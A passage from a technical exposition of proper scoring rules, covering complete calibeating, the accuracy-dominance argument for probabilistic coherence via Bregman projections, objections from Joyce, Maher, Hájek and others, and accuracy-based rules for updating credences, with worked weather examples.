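C calibeats B under the Brier loss but not under the spherical loss, which is bounded and Lipschitz. The gap is tiny under the spherical loss but large under the zero-one loss. Repeating the ten days forever leaves all the averages unchanged, so more data would not remove these gaps. Calibration carries over from one bounded proper loss to another because miscalibration under any such loss must be small when forecasts and frequencies nearly agree. Comparing refinement scores means comparing two ways of grouping the days, and different losses can rank those groupings differently, as they did with Clara and Dev.

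The method of running frequencies calibeats under every Lipschitz loss at once, but it can fail badly under a bounded loss with a jump, such as zero-one loss. Suppose dry and rainy days alternate, starting with a dry one, and the first forecaster always gives the same forecast. The second starts at 0.5 and then forecasts the running frequency of rain. The scorer counts a forecast of one half or more as a prediction of rain, and anything lower as a prediction of a dry day. Her forecast is one half before every dry day and below one half before every rainy day, so her loss is 1 every day, while any constant forecast is wrong only half the time.

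Foster and Hart solve both problems with a stricter requirement called complete calibeating. The second forecaster's average loss must match the refinement score obtained by grouping the days by both forecasts. Equivalently, she must be calibrated for every combination of the two forecasts. C fails this test because it never rained on the three days when B forecast 0.2 and C forecast 0.5. In fact, knowing both forecasts is enough to tell whether it rained on each of the ten days.

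Complete calibeating is a form of calibration, so the bound M√K applies, and success under squared error guarantees success under every bounded proper loss. Complete calibeating also means that users who have the second forecast gain nothing by also consulting the first, in any decision problem with bounded payoffs.

A forecaster can achieve it by running a separate randomized calibration procedure for each number the first forecaster uses. The guarantee is weak for records of ordinary length, because it covers the worst possible sequence of outcomes and each combination of forecasts needs its own data. If both forecasters use eleven values, as in Tampere, the part of Foster and Hart's bound that shrinks with time is 242(ln t + 1)/t after t days, on the scale of Brier's original score. It falls below 0.01 after about 330,000 daily forecasts, or roughly 900 years.

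## Coherent probabilities and the argument from accuracy

Every forecast so far has obeyed the laws of probability. People's degrees of belief, which philosophers call credences, often do not. Someone might have a credence of 0.8 that it will rain tomorrow and 0.4 that it will not. Or she might be 80% sure that Hillary Clinton will win an election but only 70% sure that a Democrat will, an example adapted from *Précis and Replies to Briggs, Joyce, and Kotzen* (Pettigrew, 2018). A person's credences are coherent if a single probability distribution over the possible outcomes gives every proposition the credence she has in it, and incoherent otherwise.

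Incoherent credences are always less accurate than some coherent alternative, whatever happens. The Brier losses of the two credences about rain add up to 0.20 if it rains and 1.00 if it stays dry. Credences of 0.7 and 0.3 would have given totals of 0.18 and 0.98, which is 0.02 lower in either case.

Predd, Seiringer and colleagues (2007), in *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules*, proved that such an improvement always exists. Take a finite list of propositions, apply a continuous strictly proper loss to each credence, and add up the losses. Then:

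- For every incoherent set of credences, some coherent set has a lower total loss in every possible outcome.
- For a coherent set, no other credences do at least as well in every outcome.

Continuity here permits an infinite penalty for being certain and wrong, so the theorem covers log loss.

### Projecting onto the coherent set

Each outcome corresponds to a vector with a 1 for every true proposition and a 0 for every false one. For "rain" and "no rain", the two vectors are (1, 0) and (0, 1). A probability distribution gives each outcome a weight, and the probability of a proposition is the total weight of the outcomes in which it is true. That total is the proposition's coordinate in the weighted average of the vectors. The coherent credences are therefore exactly the weighted averages of the outcome vectors, a fact that Predd and colleagues credit to Bruno de Finetti. For rain and no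 rain, these averages form the line segment from (1, 0) to (0, 1).

By the representation theorem, the total loss of credences c in outcome v is D(v‖c) plus a term that doesn't depend on c. We therefore need a coherent point that is closer than c to every outcome vector.

Let π be the coherent point x that minimizes D(x‖c). There is exactly one, because the coherent set is closed, bounded and convex and the divergence is strictly convex in x. This point is the Bregman projection of c, and it satisfies the Pythagorean inequality

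D(x‖c) ≥ D(x‖π) + D(π‖c)

for every coherent x. To prove this, note that by the three-point identity the left side exceeds the right by

⟨x − π, ∇Φ(π) − ∇Φ(c)⟩,

where Φ is the sum of the generators for the separate propositions. This is the slope of D(·‖c) at π in the direction of x. If it were negative, a short step from π towards x would reduce the divergence. The step would stay inside the coherent set, since that set is convex, so π would not be the minimum.

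Now let x be an outcome vector v. The inequality becomes

D(v‖π) ≤ D(v‖c) − D(π‖c).

Whatever happens, π has a lower total loss than c, by at least D(π‖c). This is positive if c is incoherent.

The other half of the theorem follows from properness. If c is coherent, some distribution P gives every proposition the same probability that c does. Only c minimizes the expected loss under P, so any other credences must have a higher loss than c in at least one outcome.

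For credences of 0.8 in rain and 0.4 in no rain, the Brier projection minimizes (r − 0.8)² + (1 − r − 0.4)², which gives r = 0.7. For log loss, we can reuse the earlier result on pooling. A credence of 0.4 in no rain amounts to a forecast of 0.6 for rain, so we can treat the two credences as rain forecasts of 0.8 and 0.6 from different forecasters. Averaging their log-odds gives a probability of 0.710.

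| Total loss | Credences | If it rains | If dry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier | 0.8 and 0.4 | 0.200 | 1.000 |
| Brier | 0.7 and 0.3 | 0.180 | 0.980 |
| Log | 0.8 and 0.4 | 0.734 | 2.526 |
| Log | 0.710 and 0.290 | 0.685 | 2.476 |

The projection lowers the Brier loss by 0.02 and the log loss by 0.049, whichever outcome occurs. The reduction is the same in both outcomes because π lies strictly between the two outcome vectors. The divergence from the forecast is smallest at π, so its slope there can't be negative in either direction along the segment and must be zero.

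In other cases, the projection lowers the penalty more for some outcomes than for others. Predd and colleagues consider two propositions, one of which implies the other. Suppose someone has a credence of 0.95 in heavy rain but only 0.55 in rain of any kind. The Brier projection changes both credences to 0.75. This lowers the penalty by 0.08 if it rains heavily or stays dry, and by 0.48 if it rains lightly.

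Other coherent credences may also be more accurate than c in every outcome, but none guarantees as large an improvement as π. For any coherent g, the mean identity shows that the average improvement over c, weighted by a distribution over outcomes that matches π, is D(π‖c) − D(π‖g). The smallest improvement can't exceed this average, so it is below D(π‖c) unless g = π.

The proof needs an extra step when a credence of 0 or 1 makes the slope infinite. Suppose someone has credences of 0 in rain and 0.4 in no rain. Under log loss, her loss is 0.916 if it stays dry and infinite if it rains. Moving to credences of 0 and 1 removes the loss if it stays dry, but the loss if it rains is still infinite. Predd and colleagues then shift a little probability to the outcomes that the credences had ruled out. For example, credences of 0.01 and 0.99 give a loss of 0.020 if it stays dry and 9.21 if it rains,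 both lower than with the original credences.

### From de Finetti to the accuracy argument

De Finetti had two arguments for coherence, one about betting and the other the domination argument for squared error. In the betting argument, if our believer will pay up to $0.80 for a ticket worth $1 if it rains, and up to $0.40 for one worth $1 if it doesn't, she can spend $1.20 on a pair of tickets that is certain to pay $1. According to *Proper scoring rules, dominated forecasts, and coherence*, de Finetti showed that both arguments lead to the same concept of coherence; the paper gives conditions under which other strictly proper losses can replace squared error. Dennis Lindley had already studied a broad class of losses in 1982, but he proved only that undominated forecasts become coherent after a suitable transformation. The 2007 preprint by Predd and colleagues describes their theorem as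 apparently new, while the abstract of the published version, *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules* (2009), says that the paper recapitulates other investigators' insights.

James Joyce turned domination into a philosophical argument in 1998. Hannes Leitgeb and Richard Pettigrew developed it in 2010, and Pettigrew gave it a book-length treatment in 2016. Its current form, as set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* (2011), runs roughly as follows:

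1. Credences are better, as a representation of the world, the more accurate they are.
2. A continuous strictly proper loss measures their inaccuracy.
3. It is irrational to hold credences if some alternative is more accurate in every outcome and nothing dominates that alternative in turn.
4. Therefore, by the theorem, incoherent credences are irrational.

The qualification in the third premise matters because sometimes every option is dominated. For example, if someone can name any whole number and receive that many dollars, she could always have named a larger one, so being dominated can't by itself make her choice irrational. The theorem satisfies the qualification because nothing dominates a coherent set of credences.

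The argument from accuracy applies even to someone who never gambles but cares about being accurate, whereas the betting argument depends on what the believer would pay for a ticket.

### Why the loss must be strictly proper

Most of the dispute concerns the second premise. The theorem fails under absolute error. In a race between three horses, credences of ⅓ in each have a total loss of 4/3 whichever horse wins, while credences of 0 in each have a total loss of only 1, even though they are incoherent. A defender of the accuracy argument needs a reason other than this result to reject absolute error.

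The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Accuracy and Veritist Accounts of Epistemic Utility for Credences* reviews several attempts. In 1998 Joyce required that the midpoint between two equally inaccurate sets of credences be more accurate than either. Patrick Maher objected in 2002 that Joyce's reasons show only that the midpoint is no less accurate, and that the domination argument can fail under this weaker condition. Leitgeb and Pettigrew's conditions single out the Brier loss, but one of these conditions makes inaccuracy depend on straight-line distance from the truth. If inaccuracy depended on the sum of absolute differences instead, the same method would single out absolute error.

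Joyce took a different approach in 2009. He argued that any coherent credences could match the objective chances, and that someone who knew only the chances would be right to adopt them as her credences. He concluded that, under a legitimate measure of accuracy, expected accuracy calculated from coherent credences should be higher for those credences than for any other set. Alan Hájek replied that credences about the chances themselves may not be possible chances. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that his objection might extend to credences about ethics or mathematics.

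The argument may also be circular. Suppose a god tells someone that an incoherent set of credences is the only rational response to her evidence. Parallel reasoning would then protect that set from domination. Replying that incoherent credences are never rational would assume what the argument was supposed to prove. Even the definition of properness weights the loss for a true proposition by p and the loss for a false one by 1 − p, as a coherent believer would. If the believer with credences of 0.8 and 0.4 used those as the weights instead, the credence in rain with the lowest weighted Brier loss would be ⅔, not 0.8.

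Robbie Williams and Pettigrew offered a justification in 2023 that doesn't mention coherent believers. They start from a remark of Frank Ramsey's about yellow toadstools: if someone must hold the same credence about each of them, the best credence that one is unwholesome is the proportion that are. Suppose, then, that k of n propositions are true and someone must have the same credence x in all of them. Her total loss is

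k ℓ(1, x) + (n − k) ℓ(0, x),

and the requirement is that this be lowest only at x = k/n. Dividing by n gives the condition for strict properness at p = k/n, and continuity extends it to the probabilities in between.

Gabrielle Kerbel proposed scoring credences by the guesses they support. Someone with a credence of q in rain must guess either that it will rain or that an event with known chance x will happen, and she guesses rain when x is below q. Averaged evenly over x from 0 to 1, her chance of a wrong guess is ½(1 − q)² if it rains and ½ + ½q² if it doesn't. Apart from the added ½ when it doesn't rain, this is half the Brier loss. Levinstein's averages over practical decisions, described earlier, also give strictly proper losses.

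These proposals give reasons for assuming strict properness beyond its convenience. However, each ties credences to something that already behaves like a probability, such as a chance, a frequency or a rule for weighing costs. They should persuade someone who accepts that tie and wonders whether all her credences must be coherent, but they have less force against someone who rejects it.

### Additivity and continuity

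A sum of losses can give some propositions more weight than others, but Levinstein pointed out in 2018 that a proposition's importance may depend on how things turn out. Facts about a particular person's happiness matter much more to someone who goes on to fall in love with that person. If the weights depend on the outcome, properness fails. For example, if an error about rain counts double when it rains, someone with a credence of 0.5 in rain minimizes her expected weighted Brier loss by moving to ⅔.

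Adding up losses also favors people with fewer opinions. Credences of 0.5 in rain and 0.5 in no rain have a total Brier loss of 0.5, but a person who has no view on the second proposition has a loss of only 0.25. Averaging doesn't solve the problem, since she could then reduce her loss to zero by being certain of an obvious tautology and having no other opinions. Jennifer Carr raised this problem in 2015. Defenders of the accuracy argument can compare only credences in the same propositions, as the theorem does, but they then have to justify that restriction.

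The theorem doesn't require the loss to be additive, meaning a sum over propositions. According to *Domination and Proper Scoring Rules* (2021), Pettigrew announced a version without this assumption, but his proof had flaws, and Michael Nielsen and Alexander Pruss found correct proofs. *Proper Scoring Rules and Domination* (Pruss, 2021) extends the result of Predd and colleagues to non-additive losses. These versions still assume continuity.

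Predd and colleagues left open whether their theorem holds for losses with jumps. An example shows that it can fail. Add the zero-one loss to the Brier loss for each proposition, counting any credence of at least 0.5 as a "yes". The sum is strictly proper but jumps at 0.5. Credences of 0.5 in rain and 0.6 in no rain have a total loss of 1.61 if it rains and 1.41 if it stays dry. The coherent credences 0.5 and 0.5 have a loss of 1.50 either way, which is worse if it stays dry. Any other coherent pair makes both yes-or-no answers wrong in one of the two cases, with a total loss above 2.5. No coherent pair therefore has a lower loss than the incoherent pair in both cases. The argument from accuracy needs the premise that a tiny change in credence shouldn't cause a jump in accuracy, which most philosophers would probably accept.

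### Which repair?

The way to repair incoherent credences depends on the loss. The obvious way to repair credences of 0.8 and 0.4 is to divide both by their sum, 1.2. This is the projection for the strictly proper loss whose penalty is −ln q − (1 − q) for a true proposition and q for a false one. This loss has weight function 1/c, and its divergence is the generalized relative entropy for positive vectors. The last column shows which coherent credences in rain have a lower loss than the original pair whether or not it rains.

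| Loss | Projected credence in rain | Guaranteed saving | Credences that do better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier | 0.700 | 0.020 | 0.684 to 0.707 |
| Log | 0.710 | 0.049 | 0.693 to 0.717 |
| Weight 1/c | 0.667 | 0.018 | 0.655 to 0.673 |

Dividing by the sum therefore increases the Brier loss when it rains, and using the log projection increases it when it doesn't. The ranges for the Brier loss and the weight 1/c don't overlap, so no coherent credences do better under both.

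Aaron Bronfman based an objection on this kind of conflict. If several measures of accuracy are legitimate, and a change that improves a believer's credences by one measure might worsen them by another, she could reasonably keep the credences she has. One reply is that only one measure is legitimate, which is why Leitgeb and Pettigrew's attempt to single out the Brier loss matters. Another is that her credences are defective by every measure, even though the better alternatives differ from one measure to the next. Similarly, a traveller knows her route is wrong if every map shows a shorter one, even if the maps show different ones, but unlike the believer, she can check which map is accurate.

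A group whose members have incoherent credences can repair them before or after pooling. *Aggregating incoherent agents who disagree* (2017) shows that, among repairs based on sums of one-variable Bregman divergences, only those using squared distance give the same result in either order when the group takes a plain average. For geometric averages, only those using generalized relative entropy do.

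### Evidence and influence

Kenny Easwaran and Branden Fitelson argued in 2012 that accuracy can conflict with evidence. Suppose someone knows that a coin has a 0.7 chance of landing heads, and has credences of 0.7 in heads and 0.6 in tails. Any credences with a lower Brier loss than hers whether the coin lands heads or tails must include a credence in heads other than 0.7, which conflicts with what she knows about the coin.

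She can avoid the conflict by comparing expected losses under the known chances. Credences of 0.7 and 0.3 then have an expected loss 0.09 lower than hers. Pettigrew generalized this comparison to cases where several chance distributions are possible. The proof is the same as before, with the possible chance distributions in place of the outcome vectors. Projecting credences onto the set of weighted averages of those distributions reduces the expected loss under each of them. Pettigrew's argument requires a stronger principle than the original, that credences are irrational if some particular alternative has a lower expected loss under every possible chance distribution.

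The argument also assumes that credences don't affect the outcome. Suppose a mind reader controls whether a proposition is true. If someone has credence 0.8 in the proposition and 0.1 in its negation, he makes it true, and her Brier loss is 0.05. If she has any other credences, he makes the proposition false when her credence in it is above one half and true otherwise, so her loss is at least 0.25. The most accurate credences she can have are therefore 0.8 and 0.1, which are incoherent because they don't sum to 1. Joyce and Pettigrew accept this verdict and restrict the argument to cases without such influence. Jason Konek and Levinstein reply that credences should fit the world instead of changing it, so dominance still applies to them. Michael Caie and Selim Berker see such cases as a reason to give up the accuracy argument.

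### Infinitely many propositions

With infinitely many propositions, the total loss may be infinite, as the Brier loss is for someone with a credence of ½ in each proposition. We can avoid this by giving the jth proposition a weight such as 1/2ʲ. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Sean Walsh extended the domination theorem to countably many propositions using a version of the Brier loss, and Mikayla Kelley and Nielsen have since generalized his result.

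Another approach is to apply the original theorem to finite subsets, since any incoherent infinite set of credences has a finite subset that is also incoherent. *On Accuracy and Coherence with Infinite Opinion Sets* (2020) allows that this could support an accuracy argument of some kind, but distinguishes it from the usual one, which scores all of a person's credences together.

Weighted Brier losses don't rule out everything that looks odd. Suppose one ticket wins a lottery with infinitely many tickets, and someone has a credence of 0 in each ticket but 1 that some ticket will win. If ticket j wins, she loses only its weight wⱼ. Any rival credences that did at least as well for every winner would need

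A ≤ 2wⱼgⱼ for every j,

where gⱼ is the rival's credence in ticket j and A is the rival's total loss if we pretend that all her original credences are the truth. Since the weights shrink to zero, A must be zero, so the rival credences are the same as the original ones. The argument therefore supports the ordinary addition law for two exclusive propositions, but not, with this loss, its extension to infinitely many.

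### Estimates of quantities

The same method works for estimates of quantities such as rainfall. Suppose someone expects 2 mm in the morning, 3 mm in the afternoon and 8 mm over the whole day. Her estimates are incoherent, since expected values must add up. The nearest coherent estimates in squared distance are 3, 4 and 7 mm. Switching to them reduces her total squared error by 3, however much rain falls.

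Campbell-Moore's result in *Accuracy, Estimates, and Representation Results* identifies the losses that we can use here. Suppose that the loss for each true value k is finite and absolutely continuous in the estimate x, which means that we can recover it by integrating its slope. If the expected value is always the unique best estimate, there is a positive weight function m with

loss = (a term that depends only on k) + ∫ |k − t| m(t) dt, over all t between k and x.

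This is the threshold formula for credences, with k in place of 0 or 1, and the integral is a Bregman divergence. The proof uses the same two-value argument as the earlier result about which losses make the mean optimal. Absolute continuity is unnecessary for credences, and Campbell-Moore conjectures that it is unnecessary here too.

In *Coherent conditional previsions and proper scoring rules*, Biazzo, Gilio and Sanfilippo study estimates that apply only if some condition holds, such as the expected rainfall if a storm arrives. They relate coherence to not being dominated for bounded strictly proper losses, and the proof again relies on Bregman divergence.

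### Changing credences

The accuracy argument also applies to learning. Suppose someone has credences of 0.5 in sun, 0.3 in dry but cloudy weather and 0.2 in rain, and then learns that it won't rain. The standard rule, conditionalization, scales up the remaining credences in proportion, to 0.625 and 0.375. Hilary Greaves and David Wallace showed in 2006 that planning to do this minimizes expected loss under any strictly proper loss, if the possible pieces of evidence are exclusive and cover every case. Each piece of evidence contributes its probability times the expected loss under the conditional distribution, which is smallest when the person reports that distribution. Ray Briggs and Pettigrew later proved a domination version. If someone plans to update in any other way, a different combination of initial credences and plan has a lower total loss in every outcome.

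Evidence can also change credences without making anything certain. For example, a glimpse through the curtains might raise the credence in rain from 0.2 to 0.6. Richard Jeffrey's rule again keeps the credences in sun and cloud in the same ratio. Leitgeb and Pettigrew instead choose, from the credences that fit the evidence, those with the lowest expected loss according to the old credences. Under the Brier loss, this lowers the credences in sun and cloud by the same amount.

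| Credences | Sun | Cloud | Rain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the glimpse | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Jeffrey's rule | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.60 |
| Lowest expected Brier loss | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.60 |

The Brier rule makes sun three times as likely as cloud, although the glimpse gave no information about which was more likely. If the credence in rain rose to 0.9, the rule would reduce the credence in cloud to zero. Levinstein considers this a reason to reject the Brier loss. But Pettigrew proved that no additive strictly proper loss gives Jeffrey's rule by this method. Log loss applied to the whole outcome does give Jeffrey's rule, but it depends only on the credence in the outcome that occurs and is not a sum of strictly proper losses for separate propositions.

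Under the old credences p, the expected loss of new credences q is H(p) + D(p‖q). Leitgeb and Pettigrew's method therefore minimizes D(p‖q), with the old credences first. A projection like the one in the domination theorem minimizes D(q‖p) instead. The order matters for log loss but not for the Brier loss. Suppose someone thinks that 0, 1 and 2 storms are equally likely, and then learns only that the expected number is 1.5.

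| Rule | No storms | One storm | Two storms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimize D(p‖q), log loss | 0.137 | 0.226 | 0.637 |
| Minimize D(q‖p), log loss | 0.116 | 0.268 | 0.616 |
| Brier loss, either order | 0.083 | 0.333 | 0.583 |

The first rule has the lowest expected log loss according to the old credences. For the second, the Pythagorean inequality guarantees that if the true distribution has a mean of 1.5, the change reduces the expected log loss by 0.197, whatever the distribution's other properties. Under the first rule, the reduction could be anything from 0.129 to 0.264. The guarantee seems the better reason for choosing a rule here, since the evidence has just shown that the old credences were wrong about the mean, which makes them a doubtful basis for choosing their replacements.

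Wang and Kim (2024), in *Credence and Belief*, study the related problem of turning credences into plain beliefs. They represent the belief that the truth lies in some set of outcomes by a distribution b that spreads probability evenly over the set, and choose the b that minimizes D(p‖b). Their central identity is

D(p‖b) = E D(v‖b) − E D(v‖p),

where E averages over the outcome vectors v using the believer's probabilities. The last term doesn't depend on b, so the belief closest to her credences is also the one with the best expected accuracy. Conversely, every continuous strictly proper loss gives a rule of this kind, provided that its expected value depends only on the credences in the propositions under consideration. Additive losses always meet this condition.

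The agreement depends on putting the credences first. Suppose someone has a credence of 0.9 in sun, 0.1 in cloud and 0 in snow. With squared distance, the closest belief is that it will be sunny. With relative entropy, that belief has infinite divergence because it rules out cloud, so she should believe only that it will be sunny or cloudy. In general, under this version of the rule, she can believe only what she is certain of. If we reverse the arguments and minimize D(b‖p), "sunny" has a divergence of 0.105 and "sunny or cloudy" has 0.511, so she should believe that it will be sunny.
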